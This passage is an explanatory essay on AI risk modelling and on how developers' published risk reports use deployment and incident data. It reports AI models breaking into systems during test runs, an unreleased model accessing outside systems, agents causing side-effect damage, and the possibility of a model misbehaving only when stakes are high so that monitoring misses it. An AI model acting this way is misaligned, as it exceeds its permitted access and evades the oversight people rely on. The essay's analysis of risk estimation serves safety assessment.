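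The inputs to a risk model are less reliable than the mathematics. When *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* compared human experts with a language model on the same risk model, the language model gave much more pessimistic estimates of how useful a top score on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, would be to a real attacker. Data from deployment could help settle such disagreements, but organisations often keep breaches private, and attackers don't publish their failed attempts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that large networks are difficult to compute and require a great many probabilities. Most of these will be estimates based on judgement.

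An incident can also show that the risk model lacks a pathway. *RiskLens* (2026), built from product listings and the AIAAIC incident collection, ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product, using shared features and similar descriptions. A company could check whether its risk model includes a pathway to each of the top-ranked incidents. If one is missing, the company should add it before adjusting any numbers.

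### What companies' risk reports do with deployment data

Developers now publish risk assessments and revise them as they release models. Some of these are safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for the contents of the company's risk reports and for outside review. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February and plans a new edition every three to six months.

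These reports use deployment data mainly as background for their arguments. The February report includes experience with earlier models among its reasons for expecting new ones to be safe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also lists patterns of deployment and usage as evidence. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This gives the direction of the change, but without a numerical rate nobody can calculate how much a given number of incidents should change the assessment.

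METR made a similar criticism of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had not said how often misaligned behaviour would have to occur to count against its claim that the model lacked dangerous goals, and it had made few predictions that later evidence could prove wrong. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

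Weeks without a reported incident are stronger evidence of safety the more likely it is that a dangerous model would have caused an incident that somebody noticed. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous starts at 2%. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a noticed incident in that time, the absence of one lowers the probability to about 1%. If the chance was only 10%, the probability falls to about 1.8%.

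There are reasons to think monitoring has a low chance of revealing that a model is prone to serious misbehaviour. In his commentary on Anthropic's August report, thezvi objects to the argument that its monitoring would have caught such misbehaviour. Anthropic found Claude's three break-ins during test runs only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. He also suggests that a model might misbehave only when it has a lot to gain, which may not happen in weeks of ordinary use.

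The August report calculates risk as the probability of misalignment, multiplied by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. According to thezvi, the individual claims together imply a very low risk, but Anthropic raised its rating to low because uncertainty had increased. He agrees with the higher rating, though he doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in the formula. He objects more strongly to the report's focus on deliberate harm by a model. Most of the damage in OpenAI's incidents was a side effect of the agents pursuing other aims, so a list of deliberate pathways could miss the next such incident.

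New information can also change an old assessment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised a rating in its February report from very low to low after discovering that its classifiers had not screened 133 million contractor exchanges. The February report had not covered the platforms where those exchanges occurred. Companies should therefore record which monitors were running, and on what traffic, each time they publish an estimate.

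Not every company has a procedure for making such revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a score of 10% for its mechanism to incorporate new risks found after release. Google had committed to updating its list of risk areas at least once a year, but not to revising its risk models when monitoring revealed a new danger.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to publicly released models and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during testing, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also admitted its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them.
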